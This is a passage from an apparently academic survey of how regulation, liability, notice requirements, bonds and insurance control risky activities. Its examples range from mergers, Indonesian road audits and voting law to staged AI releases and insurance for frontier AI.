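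Much of this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, since a limit can't make a reluctant developer run a larger trial. The second is that the regulator's beliefs are the right ones for measuring welfare. If the developer is right that the risk is 2 percent, the same policy makes the trial too small and may stop a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree, which is close to Shavell's original case for liability. Their result is therefore most useful where nobody has good evidence yet, because the developer's confidence is not a sign of better knowledge and a trial can produce facts that neither side had.

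The policy also works only if someone can reverse the release. If a release is permanent, the model has no later decision that the trial could inform, so the regulator should permit a product if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbid it otherwise.

### Learning by waiting and learning by adopting

Some facts about a technology emerge without anyone using it, because researchers study it or testing methods improve. Economists who model AI regulation give different advice depending on whether they assume that society must use the technology to learn about its risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which is a reason to delay. Gans assumes in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*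 (2025) that society learns only through adoption. This can be a reason to adopt faster, as long as adoption is reversible.

In the example with outcomes of +10 and −14, the value of waiting depends on this assumption. If the truth will come out after one period whether or not anyone acts, waiting yields nothing in that period and then a gain of 30 half the time. Its expected value is 15, which beats acting first at any k. If the truth comes out only through use, waiting is worth nothing, and acting first is better whenever k is below 26.

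A town that waits to see whether a new disinfectant is safe usually learns from another town that didn't wait. If every town waits, none of them finds out whether it is safe. Finding some side effects takes both use and time. For example, giving a drug to a million people for a month can't reveal an illness that takes ten years to develop.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to expand a technology and can never scale back. The firm learns by expanding but may lock in a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

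They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts each period as it learns. For example, a regulator could permit 10,000 users in the first year and 100,000 in the second if nothing goes wrong, but keep the limit at 10,000 if there are signs of harm. The firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

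Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might learn and however strongly it favours expansion. This is because a firm eager to expand will hold back only if it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something important soon. Society would want it to hold back in those cases too, so the regulator can safely leave that choice to the firm and needs only to keep it from expanding too fast.

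*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax on each step of expansion doesn't protect society as well as a hard cap. Suppose a technology could cause a rare disaster. Each month without one makes the firm slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to take the next step. A regulator with the same information might want to stop, but the firm continues until the disaster happens. Under such a tax, there is no limit to how badly society can do in the worst case. A hard cap stops expansion at a point that doesn't depend on the firm's confidence.

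If the technology can expand only in a finite number of steps, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one of these robust policies that the regulator would never want to replace later. The regulator therefore doesn't have to promise to keep it, whereas some remedies for the chilling effect rely on promises that a regulator may be tempted to break.

These are strong results about the form of the policy, but they don't establish what the cap should be. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and the guarantee will then rest on the wrong beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because AI systems have not caused significant harm since then and people have learned a great deal from building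 larger ones.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos. Guerreiro and colleagues present it as a real example of the trial they model in their paper, in which a limited release provides information about risks before a wider one. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its dangers.

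Delaying a model's release can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence about Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its ability to hack into computer systems. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works when waiting also gives society time to reduce the danger.

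In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The sequence resembles a staged release, but Anthropic chose the trial users and decided when to widen access. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer that would suffer some of the harm runs trials even without regulation. But it exposes more users than the regulator would, and then releases some products that the regulator would have withdrawn.

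## Whether harm is noticed and traced

In the accident model, q is a single number, but several things have to happen before an injurer pays. Someone has to notice the harm, suspect that it had a cause, work out who was responsible, decide that a suit is worth bringing, and have enough proof to win. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, q is only about 33 percent.

### Why injurers escape

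Delay makes every step harder. If a solvent leaks into wells and people fall ill twenty years later, some of them will have moved away, the firm may have closed, and the inspection records may be lost.

Harm spread over many victims often goes unpunished even when everybody knows about it. A leak that forces 10,000 households to spend $30 each on bottled water causes $300,000 of harm, but no household will hire a lawyer over $30. A class action can combine their claims, but somebody has to organise it.

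When an illness has several possible causes, a court may be unable to connect it to a leak. Suppose 100 people in a region normally get a certain cancer each decade, and a leak raises the number to 130. The leak caused 30 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is 30 in 130, or 23 percent. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant probably caused the harm, so all 130 patients would lose. If the leak had caused 110 cases, the chance would be 52 percent for each of the 210 patients, and the firm might have to compensate all of them.

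Some harm looks like bad luck. If a town normally has two cases of a rare illness a year and a leak adds a third, nobody is likely to investigate, because chance alone would produce three or more cases in about one year in three. A single family can't find the pattern, but a health agency that compares many towns over many years might.

### Multiplying damages

The standard reply is to multiply damages by 1/q, the correction that Schmitz's argument relies on. A firm that can pay then minimises

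x + p(x)·q·(h/q) = x + p(x)h

which is the social objective.

If a leak would do $50,000 of harm and p(x) = e^(−0.1x) as before, first-best care is $85. If the firm has to pay after only one leak in five, a leak costs it $10,000 on average, so it spends only $69 on care, and the chance of a leak rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. Raising damages to $250,000 brings care back to $85.

Of that $250,000, $50,000 compensates the victim and the other $200,000 is punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead require outrageous conduct. Calandrillo (2012) criticises this requirement because a firm that did nothing outrageous may still have escaped paying for earlier harm.

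The multiplier also requires the court to know q, but the cases that would reveal it never reach a court. If the true q is 20 percent but the court believes it is 50 percent, it will award $100,000 and the firm will spend $76 on care. If the court believes q is 10 percent, it will award $500,000 and the firm will spend $92. A firm can also lower its own q by hiding leaks, and the multiplier gives it more reason to do so, because each hidden leak saves it $250,000 instead of $50,000.

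Legal limits can also keep awards below the amount needed. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A ratio of nine to one makes the total ten times the harm, which is enough only if the harm leads to payment at least 10 percent of the time. If it leads to payment one time in fifty, the ratio would have to be 49 to 1. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which is close to what the multiplier does.

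Even without legal limits, the firm may not have $250,000, and if q is zero, no multiplier can help. The alternative is to raise q by making people report what they do or by sending someone to check. Studies of American mergers and Indonesian roads measured the effects of a government doing less or more of this.

### Mergers that nobody had to report

The harm from a merger between local competitors can be hard to notice. Customers pay slightly more or get slightly worse service, and most will blame something else. Congress banned anticompetitive mergers long before it required companies to report them, so for decades companies merged and combined their operations before the government found out. The challenge to one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

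The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before a large merger and then wait, usually for 10 to 30 days. The government still has to go to court to block the deal. In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. Mergers below the threshold remained illegal if they harmed competition, and the government could sue over them at any time.

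Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure the effect of notice. He compared mergers that the change exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report. He also compared mergers within an industry, which are more likely to join competitors, with mergers across industries. So neither a general boom in mergers nor a boom in mergers of all sizes between competitors would explain the result.

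Notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between companies in the same industry then rose sharply among exempt deals but not among larger ones. The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (Wollmann, 2018) estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year, involving businesses with about $53 billion of output over ten years. The estimate barely changed when Wollmann excluded either deals above $150 million or the software industry.

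The total may be larger, because these figures leave out mergers whose price the companies never published. Wollmann later found, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, that such mergers made up about 60 percent of all deals between 1994 and 2011. Among them, mergers within and across industries rose and fell together before 2001, but afterward those within an industry rose relative to the others. Companies seem to have kept quiet about some deals so that the government would not notice them.

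Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the 2019 study did not show that the additional mergers were harmful. Some may have saved money, and two companies in the same broad industry category may not compete. The government also blocked very few mergers, an average of 13 a year before the change and 9 afterward, out of more than 3,000.

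These are fair objections to calling the additional mergers harmful, and Wollmann acknowledged that his data could not settle whether they were. But companies mostly don't propose mergers they expect the government to block, and the rise after 2001 suggests that many had been holding back. The small number of blocked mergers therefore doesn't show that notice was unimportant.

*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann), a later study of kidney dialysis clinics, has direct evidence of harm. It covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in up to about 90 percent of cases. For unreported purchases the rate stayed close to zero, even when one company ended up owning every clinic in the area. After unreported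 purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 percent.

He estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis purchase would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves out companies' reporting costs and relies on a model of what they would have done. Dialysis may also be an extreme case, since patients have to visit a nearby clinic several times a week. Still, the benefits exceed the costs by so much that requiring notice would probably be worthwhile even under much less favourable assumptions.

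### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, the economist Benjamin Olken (2007) tested the effect of raising the chance of detection, using a sample of 608 Indonesian villages that had each received about $8,800, mostly to surface a dirt road. A government auditor normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly chose some groups of neighbouring villages and told them, after they had received the money but before they began building, that an auditor would certainly come and would read the findings aloud at a public meeting.

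Theft from a road project is easy to miss because a new road with too little rock looks much like any other. Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Since some material is always lost during building, his team also built four short test roads to find out how much.

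In villages where no audit was announced, about 28 percent of the reported spending was missing. The figure was about 8 percentage points lower where villagers expected an audit. Nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities rather than inflated prices, and prices are easier for an outsider to check.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than the rest. The organisers knew while they were buying gravel that somebody would check, and that was enough without anyone approving each purchase.

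Even so, almost 20 percent of the money was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit. An audit did not guarantee punishment. The auditors reported some problem in 90 percent of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a badly run tender, which is not enough to convict anybody of theft. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from an embarrassing report.

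Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project in the audited villages. Olken notes that they may have been better workers, but he finds the evidence more consistent with favouritism.

He also tested whether villagers could check the spending themselves. Hundreds of written invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40 percent. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and had little effect on the total amount missing. Workers have a strong reason to complain about wages they never received, but a thinner layer of rock harms each villager only a little, and each can hope that someone else will complain. The same problem keeps 10,000 households from suing over $30 of bottled water.

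### Clearing changes to voting rules in advance

American voting law has used both prior approval and later lawsuits. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, certain states and counties, mostly in the South, could not change any voting rule until the attorney general or a federal court in Washington approved it. They had to show that the change would not discriminate by race. Elsewhere, people who objected to a new rule had to sue.

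The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some state and local governments to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, because lawsuits had failed to stop racial discrimination in voting. The discrimination was often widely known, but the federal government had spent years suing one county at a time, and each suit took so long that officials could hold several elections under an unlawful rule before they lost. Some officials who lost then replaced the forbidden rule with another that had the same effect. When the Supreme Court upheld the Act in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), it accepted that Congress could shift "the advantage of time and inertia" from those who discriminated to their victims.

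In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed clearance, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. This ended nearly all advance clearance. The majority noted that the attorney general had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade but to only 0.16 percent in the decade before Congress renewed the Act in 2006. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the rate had fallen because clearance worked. As with blocked mergers, the number of refusals can't show whether she was right, because officials who expected a refusal may not have proposed the change.

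Studies disagree about whether ending clearance widened the gap between Black and white turnout. Kyle Raze, in *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (2022), found that it did not, while Billings and colleagues, in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (2024), found that it did. The Brennan Center for Justice, which supports restoring clearance, reported in 2024 that the gap had grown almost twice as fast in places that had needed clearance as in similar places elsewhere. Desmond Ang, in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019), found that places that came under clearance in 1975 had turnout 4 to 8 percentage points higher in the long run.

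The disagreement is partly about which places and elections to compare. Turnout is also an incomplete measure of harm. Campaigners may respond to a restrictive rule by bringing more people to the polls, which hides the rule's effect. A district map can also weaken a group's votes by spreading its members thinly across districts, even if all of them vote.

### Suits over voting after *Louisiana v. Callais*

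After 2013, Section 2 of the Act still allowed voters to sue over discriminatory rules and maps anywhere in the country, but this could take a long time, as it did in Louisiana. After the 2020 census, the state drew six congressional districts, one with a Black majority. Voters and civil rights groups sued, and the legislature eventually added a second Black-majority district. Other voters then sued, arguing that the state had unlawfully used race to draw it.

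On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of the second group in *Louisiana v. Callais*. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that challengers under Section 2 must now offer evidence supporting a "strong inference" of intentional racial discrimination. Previously, they could win without evidence of intent by showing that a map left minority voters with less opportunity to elect the candidates they preferred.

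Challengers also have to show that race, rather than party, explains where the lines run. Federal courts don't stop states from drawing maps to help a political party, and in much of the South race and party preference are closely correlated. If either could explain the lines, the challengers lose, as patients do in the cancer example when their illness has another possible cause. The majority worried that challengers could otherwise present a complaint about party advantage as one about race. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that proving a racial motive is "nearly impossible", and that a state would only have to say it was helping a party.

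The *Callais* decision has already affected other cases. In August, a federal appeals court sent back a case that Black voters in Georgia had won in 2023 (Rice, 2026, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia*). In October, the Supreme Court did the same with two cases from Washington state (Hutzler, 2026, *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*). Mississippi was due to hold special elections for its supreme court after Black voters won a suit, but *Callais* undid that victory (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). The group that won in Louisiana is now challenging the state's last majority-Black congressional district (Black Information Network, 2026, *‘We’re Going To Fight’: Louisiana’s Last Majority-Black District Faces New Legal Challenge*).

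People can still sue over voting rules, but cases like those in Georgia and Washington are now much harder to win. The justices disagreed about how often legislatures use party as a cover for race, which determines whether this change corrects an error or creates one. Either way, it makes later lawsuits a weaker replacement for clearance.

### Notice without a veto

An approval requirement always includes notice, because applicants have to tell the reviewer what they plan to do. But a government can require notice without giving anyone the power to refuse. The cases above combined notice and approval in different ways.

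| Arrangement | When officials learn of the action | Can they stop it without going to court? |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Before the merger | No, but the companies must wait |
| Announced audit | While the road is being built or afterward | No |
| Voting clearance | Before the change takes effect | Yes |

American merger law and the Indonesian audits are therefore evidence about notice and checking more than about permission. The 2001 exemption removed only the information and the short waiting period, and that nearly ended investigations of the exempt deals.

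Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, tested the effect of notice without a waiting period. A company with publicly traded shares must promptly tell investors about a completed merger worth at least 10 percent of its assets, and antitrust officials read these reports too. Among mergers too small for advance notification, the share with such a report rose by 34 percent at the 10 percent threshold, and the share between companies in the same industry fell by 11 percent. The same-industry share did not fall in this way among mergers that the government already knew about. Since the reports come after the merger and give nobody a veto, the most likely explanation is that some companies avoided deals they would have had to reveal.

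Notice could do the same for the chemical tank. Suppose a law required the firm to register what it stores, test the neighbours' wells every month and publish the results. If this raised q from 20 to 80 percent for a leak that would do $50,000 of harm, the firm would increase its spending on care from $69 to $83, close to the first-best $85. Nobody would have to multiply the damages, and the firm could fill its tank without waiting for permission. Milton's register of printers worked on the same principle, and so would a log of an AI agent's actions.

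When k rises after the action, as it does in mergers, notice a month beforehand is worth more than notice a month later. A month's delay is also much shorter than many approval processes require. Reporting still costs money, and governments disagree about how much information to ask for. Wollmann reports that a Texas court struck down an American rule that demanded more information about mergers, while Washington, California and Colorado have adopted their own notification laws.

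In voting law, *Shelby County* ended the requirement that some places notify the federal government of changes to their voting rules, along with the government's power to block those changes. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2021, but the Senate did not, would have restored clearance in some places and required every state to publish late changes to its rules for federal elections. Publication would help people find out about changes in time to sue, but it would not help them prove why a legislature drew a map as it did. Challengers must now prove this under *Callais*, whereas clearance had required the state to show that its purpose was not discriminatory.

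## Whether the party at fault can pay

Even if victims can prove their case, the firm may have no money to pay them. In 1973 the American manufacturer Allied Chemical handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River, and Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid the fine.

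### Too little care and too much activity

Judgment-proof firms like Life Sciences take too little care, as the accident model predicts. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that they also engage in activities they should avoid, because they weigh their gain against only a small part of the expected harm.

In the illustration with p(x) = 1/(1+x), suppose an accident would do harm of 1,000, in thousands of dollars, and victims always sue. Suppose also that care takes effort rather than money, so it doesn't reduce the firm's assets. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of y, up to 1,000, chooses care of √y − 1.

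| Firm's assets | Care | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected payment by the firm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 32% | 5.3 | 318 |
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 19 | 109 |
| 300 | 16.3 | 6% | 34 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 30.6 | 3% | 62 | 62 |

If the activity is worth 20 to any firm that does it, a firm that can pay in full will decline it, but the firms with assets of 10 and 100 will go ahead. The firms that do the activity are therefore the ones that do it most dangerously.

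Negligence does better than strict liability at getting poor firms to take care. A firm that takes the required level of care escapes liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability taking care only lowers its chance of having to pay. In the illustration, a firm with assets just above 250 takes first-best care of 30.6 under negligence but only about 14.8 under strict liability. Firms with less than that ignore the negligence standard, and negligence still doesn't limit how much of the activity firms do.

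Poor firms also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If a firm with assets of $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### How firms use limited liability

A large firm can deliberately give its dangerous work to a small company with little money to pay for any harm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that diseases appearing long after exposure encourage this, because the small company may have closed by the time workers fall ill.

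Ringleb and Wiggins tested the argument with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later chapter, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. This fits their argument, but entry is indirect evidence, because small firms will also enter if greater liability makes it cheaper to produce on a small scale than on a large one, even if all of them can pay damages.

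Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, while the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison hid its benefits. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe, but they also saw signs that riskier production had moved to small firms. Another version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. A count of new firms would miss a shift of production to existing ones.

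A Supreme Court ruling provides better evidence, because it changed the law for some plants and left it much the same for others. Under the federal Superfund law, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some appeals courts made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected these tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself.

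Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where courts already used a narrow test. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so a change affecting a whole company or a particular chemical would not explain the result.

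Over the next five years, the plants with newly protected parents increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries in weak financial condition, where a parent's protection matters most.

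Corporate structure may also matter. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which each additional layer of companies was associated with a 39 percent increase in toxic emissions. But corporations may add layers because their work already pollutes heavily, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of the ruling.

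### What happened when Texas required bonds

A bond secures money before the harm occurs. The firm deposits a sum, or pays an insurer to guarantee it, and the state can draw on it if the firm fails to meet its obligations. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds. Producers are supposed to plug their wells when they finish with them, because an open well can pollute groundwater, but a bankrupt producer may abandon its wells unplugged, leaving what are called orphan wells.

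Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Starting in March 2002, each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't need them yet.

Many small producers left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* estimates that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent. The share rose from 17 percent the year before to 28 percent among the smallest fifth of firms, and stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. Output from the smaller firms that remained fell by about 5 percent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

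The environmental results improved. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement took full effect and about 3 a month afterward. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51 percent.

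Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the blowout data are weaker evidence than the violations. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones. A general improvement in technology or enforcement would probably have affected both groups. Some of the gain came from the worst firms leaving rather than from firms taking more care, but this also fits the theory, which predicts that judgment-proof firms engage in too much risky activity as well as take too little care.

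Bonds have not ended the problem in Texas or elsewhere. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells often pass to low-revenue firms. These wells then produce about as much as similar wells that stay with their owners, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

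Part of the difficulty is that bonds are too small. If plugging a well costs $50,000 and the bond is $5,000, the owner saves $45,000 by walking away. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reports that existing bonds fall far short of the estimated $151.3 billion the government would need for cleanup if companies left it the job. A small bond can still keep out bad operators if the insurer that guarantees it charges them more, as insurers did in Texas. But it gives a firm already in trouble little reason to plug its wells.

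### Minimum assets, parents and lenders

The state could instead require anyone starting a dangerous activity to have a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out the people with the least to lose, but also some whose activity would be worthwhile. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only $100,000. If the state requires assets of $2 million, it excludes firms that would have been willing to pay the $100,000.

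In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that a minimum asset requirement is worth having if people's average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care, p(0)h, where h is the size of the harm if an accident happens. The best minimum is always below h, because someone with assets just short of h already has nearly the right incentives. Excluding that person prevents very little harm and may stop a useful activity.

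Making a firm's parent company and lenders liable adds their assets to the firm's. If a parent company or bank can see how carefully the firm operates, it can insist on better precautions. If a bank can't see this, it will charge a higher interest rate to cover its risk. The firm then has less left to lose and may take less care. Shavell cites Pitchford, who for this reason recommends making lenders liable for only part of the harm.

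Criminal penalties can deter someone who has no money, although prison is expensive for the state. A safety standard also works on a poor firm, but the firm can still do too much of the risky activity.

### When insurance reduces risk and when it only spreads it

Compulsory insurance lets a firm with few assets pay for the expected harm in advance through its premium. The chemical plant in Shavell's example would pay a premium of about $100,000 and would not need $2 million in assets. Some people still couldn't afford the premium, so the best level of required cover may be less than the full harm.

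Whether insurance also makes the firm more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful it is. Suppose a firm with assets of $100,000 can lower the chance of a much larger harm by a tenth of a percentage point. Without insurance, this saves the firm $100 in expected payments. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer that notices the improvement, it saves $500 on the premium. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better for society than the best asset requirement.

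If insurers can't observe care, insurance can make accidents more likely, even when it lets victims collect in full. Suppose an accident would do $100,000 of harm and a $2,490 precaution lowers its chance from 15 to 10 percent. An uninsured person with assets of $50,000 will take the precaution, because it saves $2,500 in expected payments. Suppose instead that the law requires enough insurance for the policy and the person's remaining assets together to cover the full $100,000. The premium is about $8,800, which leaves the person with about $41,200 to lose. The precaution then saves the person only about $2,060, so it is no longer worth taking.

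*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines insurance for frontier AI. Insurance gives policyholders less reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. An insurer can inspect, set premiums according to risk, leave part of each loss with the policyholder and refuse to cover bad practices. Some insurers have done these things well and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to complete box-ticking exercises and hide information.

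Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers. When smaller accidents harm customers, the firm already has a reason to be careful because it wants to keep selling its product. Shavell likewise finds that insurance and asset requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm can harm only its customers and they understand the risk.

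For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would prohibit pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because they add no outside money or independent judgement. A shared insurer would have more reason to fund safety research, because it would benefit whichever developer used the results. It also wouldn't need to cut prices to compete.

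The proposal is sensible where an insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. This is hard with a technology that has no record of the catastrophes the insurance would cover. An insurer that can't do this will charge every developer much the same premium, which will weaken their incentive to be safe, as insurance did in Shavell's second example. A monopoly also has less reason than a competitive insurer to assess each developer accurately. Trout works for an AI insurance company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

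In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects to relying on liability insurance for ordinary injuries. Many scholars want businesses that sell AI to be strictly liable because it is hard to prove why an AI system made a decision. Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance, so consumers would pay twice for much of the same cover.

Suppose an AI product injures one user in 1,000 and treating each injury costs $50,000. Health insurance covers this for about $50 per user. If the maker becomes strictly liable and injuries fall by a tenth, health insurance will cost $45 per user, but the product's price will rise by $45 to pay for the maker's insurance, so users will pay $90 in total for protection that used to cost $50.

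This argument is good when the two policies pay for the same loss. If health insurers can reclaim their payments from the maker, their premiums should fall, and most of the duplication will disappear, leaving mainly the cost of handling claims. The argument is also weaker for catastrophes whose losses far exceed the victims' own insurance. In a later paper, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld defends a narrower strict liability that applies when an AI product performs more dangerously than properly warned consumers would expect.

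### Nuclear power's cap and insurance pool

Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurance has been compulsory for American nuclear plants and liability has been capped. At the time, private insurers would insure each plant for only $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and Congress capped liability at the total of $560 million.

A pool funded by reactor owners has since replaced the government's share. Since 2024, each site has had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions can reach about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability unless Congress changes the law.

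The pool funded by reactor owners can pay a sum that few of them could pay alone. But it spreads the cost more than it places it on the party at fault, because the owner of the damaged reactor contributes no more than the owner of a safe reactor across the country. For many owners, the largest loss from an accident would be their own plant.

The insurance pool gives nuclear plant owners a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their safety. Fear of public anger and tighter regulation probably mattered at least as much as the pool. Every plant also needs a government licence, so we can't isolate the effect of insurance from the industry's safety record.

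In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, more than ten times the American pool. Japan had not capped the operator's liability, but the state still had to rescue the company, because removing a cap lets victims claim more without giving the operator the money to pay them.

Trout has presented nuclear power as a precedent for AI. A pool of five AI developers would have to collect more than $3 billion from each to match the American reactor pool. Some developers could raise this much, but the pool would have difficulty collecting the money if one of them failed and the accident also ruined the others' business.

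### Harm beyond any fortune

Higher damages for ordinary accidents can partly make up for the lack of full liability for catastrophic harm that nobody could pay for. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, *Economic Journal*, 2026) studies products such as self-driving cars, in which the human user and the AI can both cause accidents. The AI may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. The maker then does not bear the full cost of that harm, so it gives the AI too much autonomy.

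For example, suppose each additional unit of autonomous driving causes $100 of expected harm through ordinary crashes and $50 through a rare fleet-wide failure that the maker could never pay for. If courts set damages for ordinary crashes at 150 percent of the harm, the maker will expect to pay $150 per unit and will choose the right amount of autonomy. The extra damages make up for those the maker couldn't pay after a fleet-wide failure, much as the damages multiplier makes up for harm that nobody traces.

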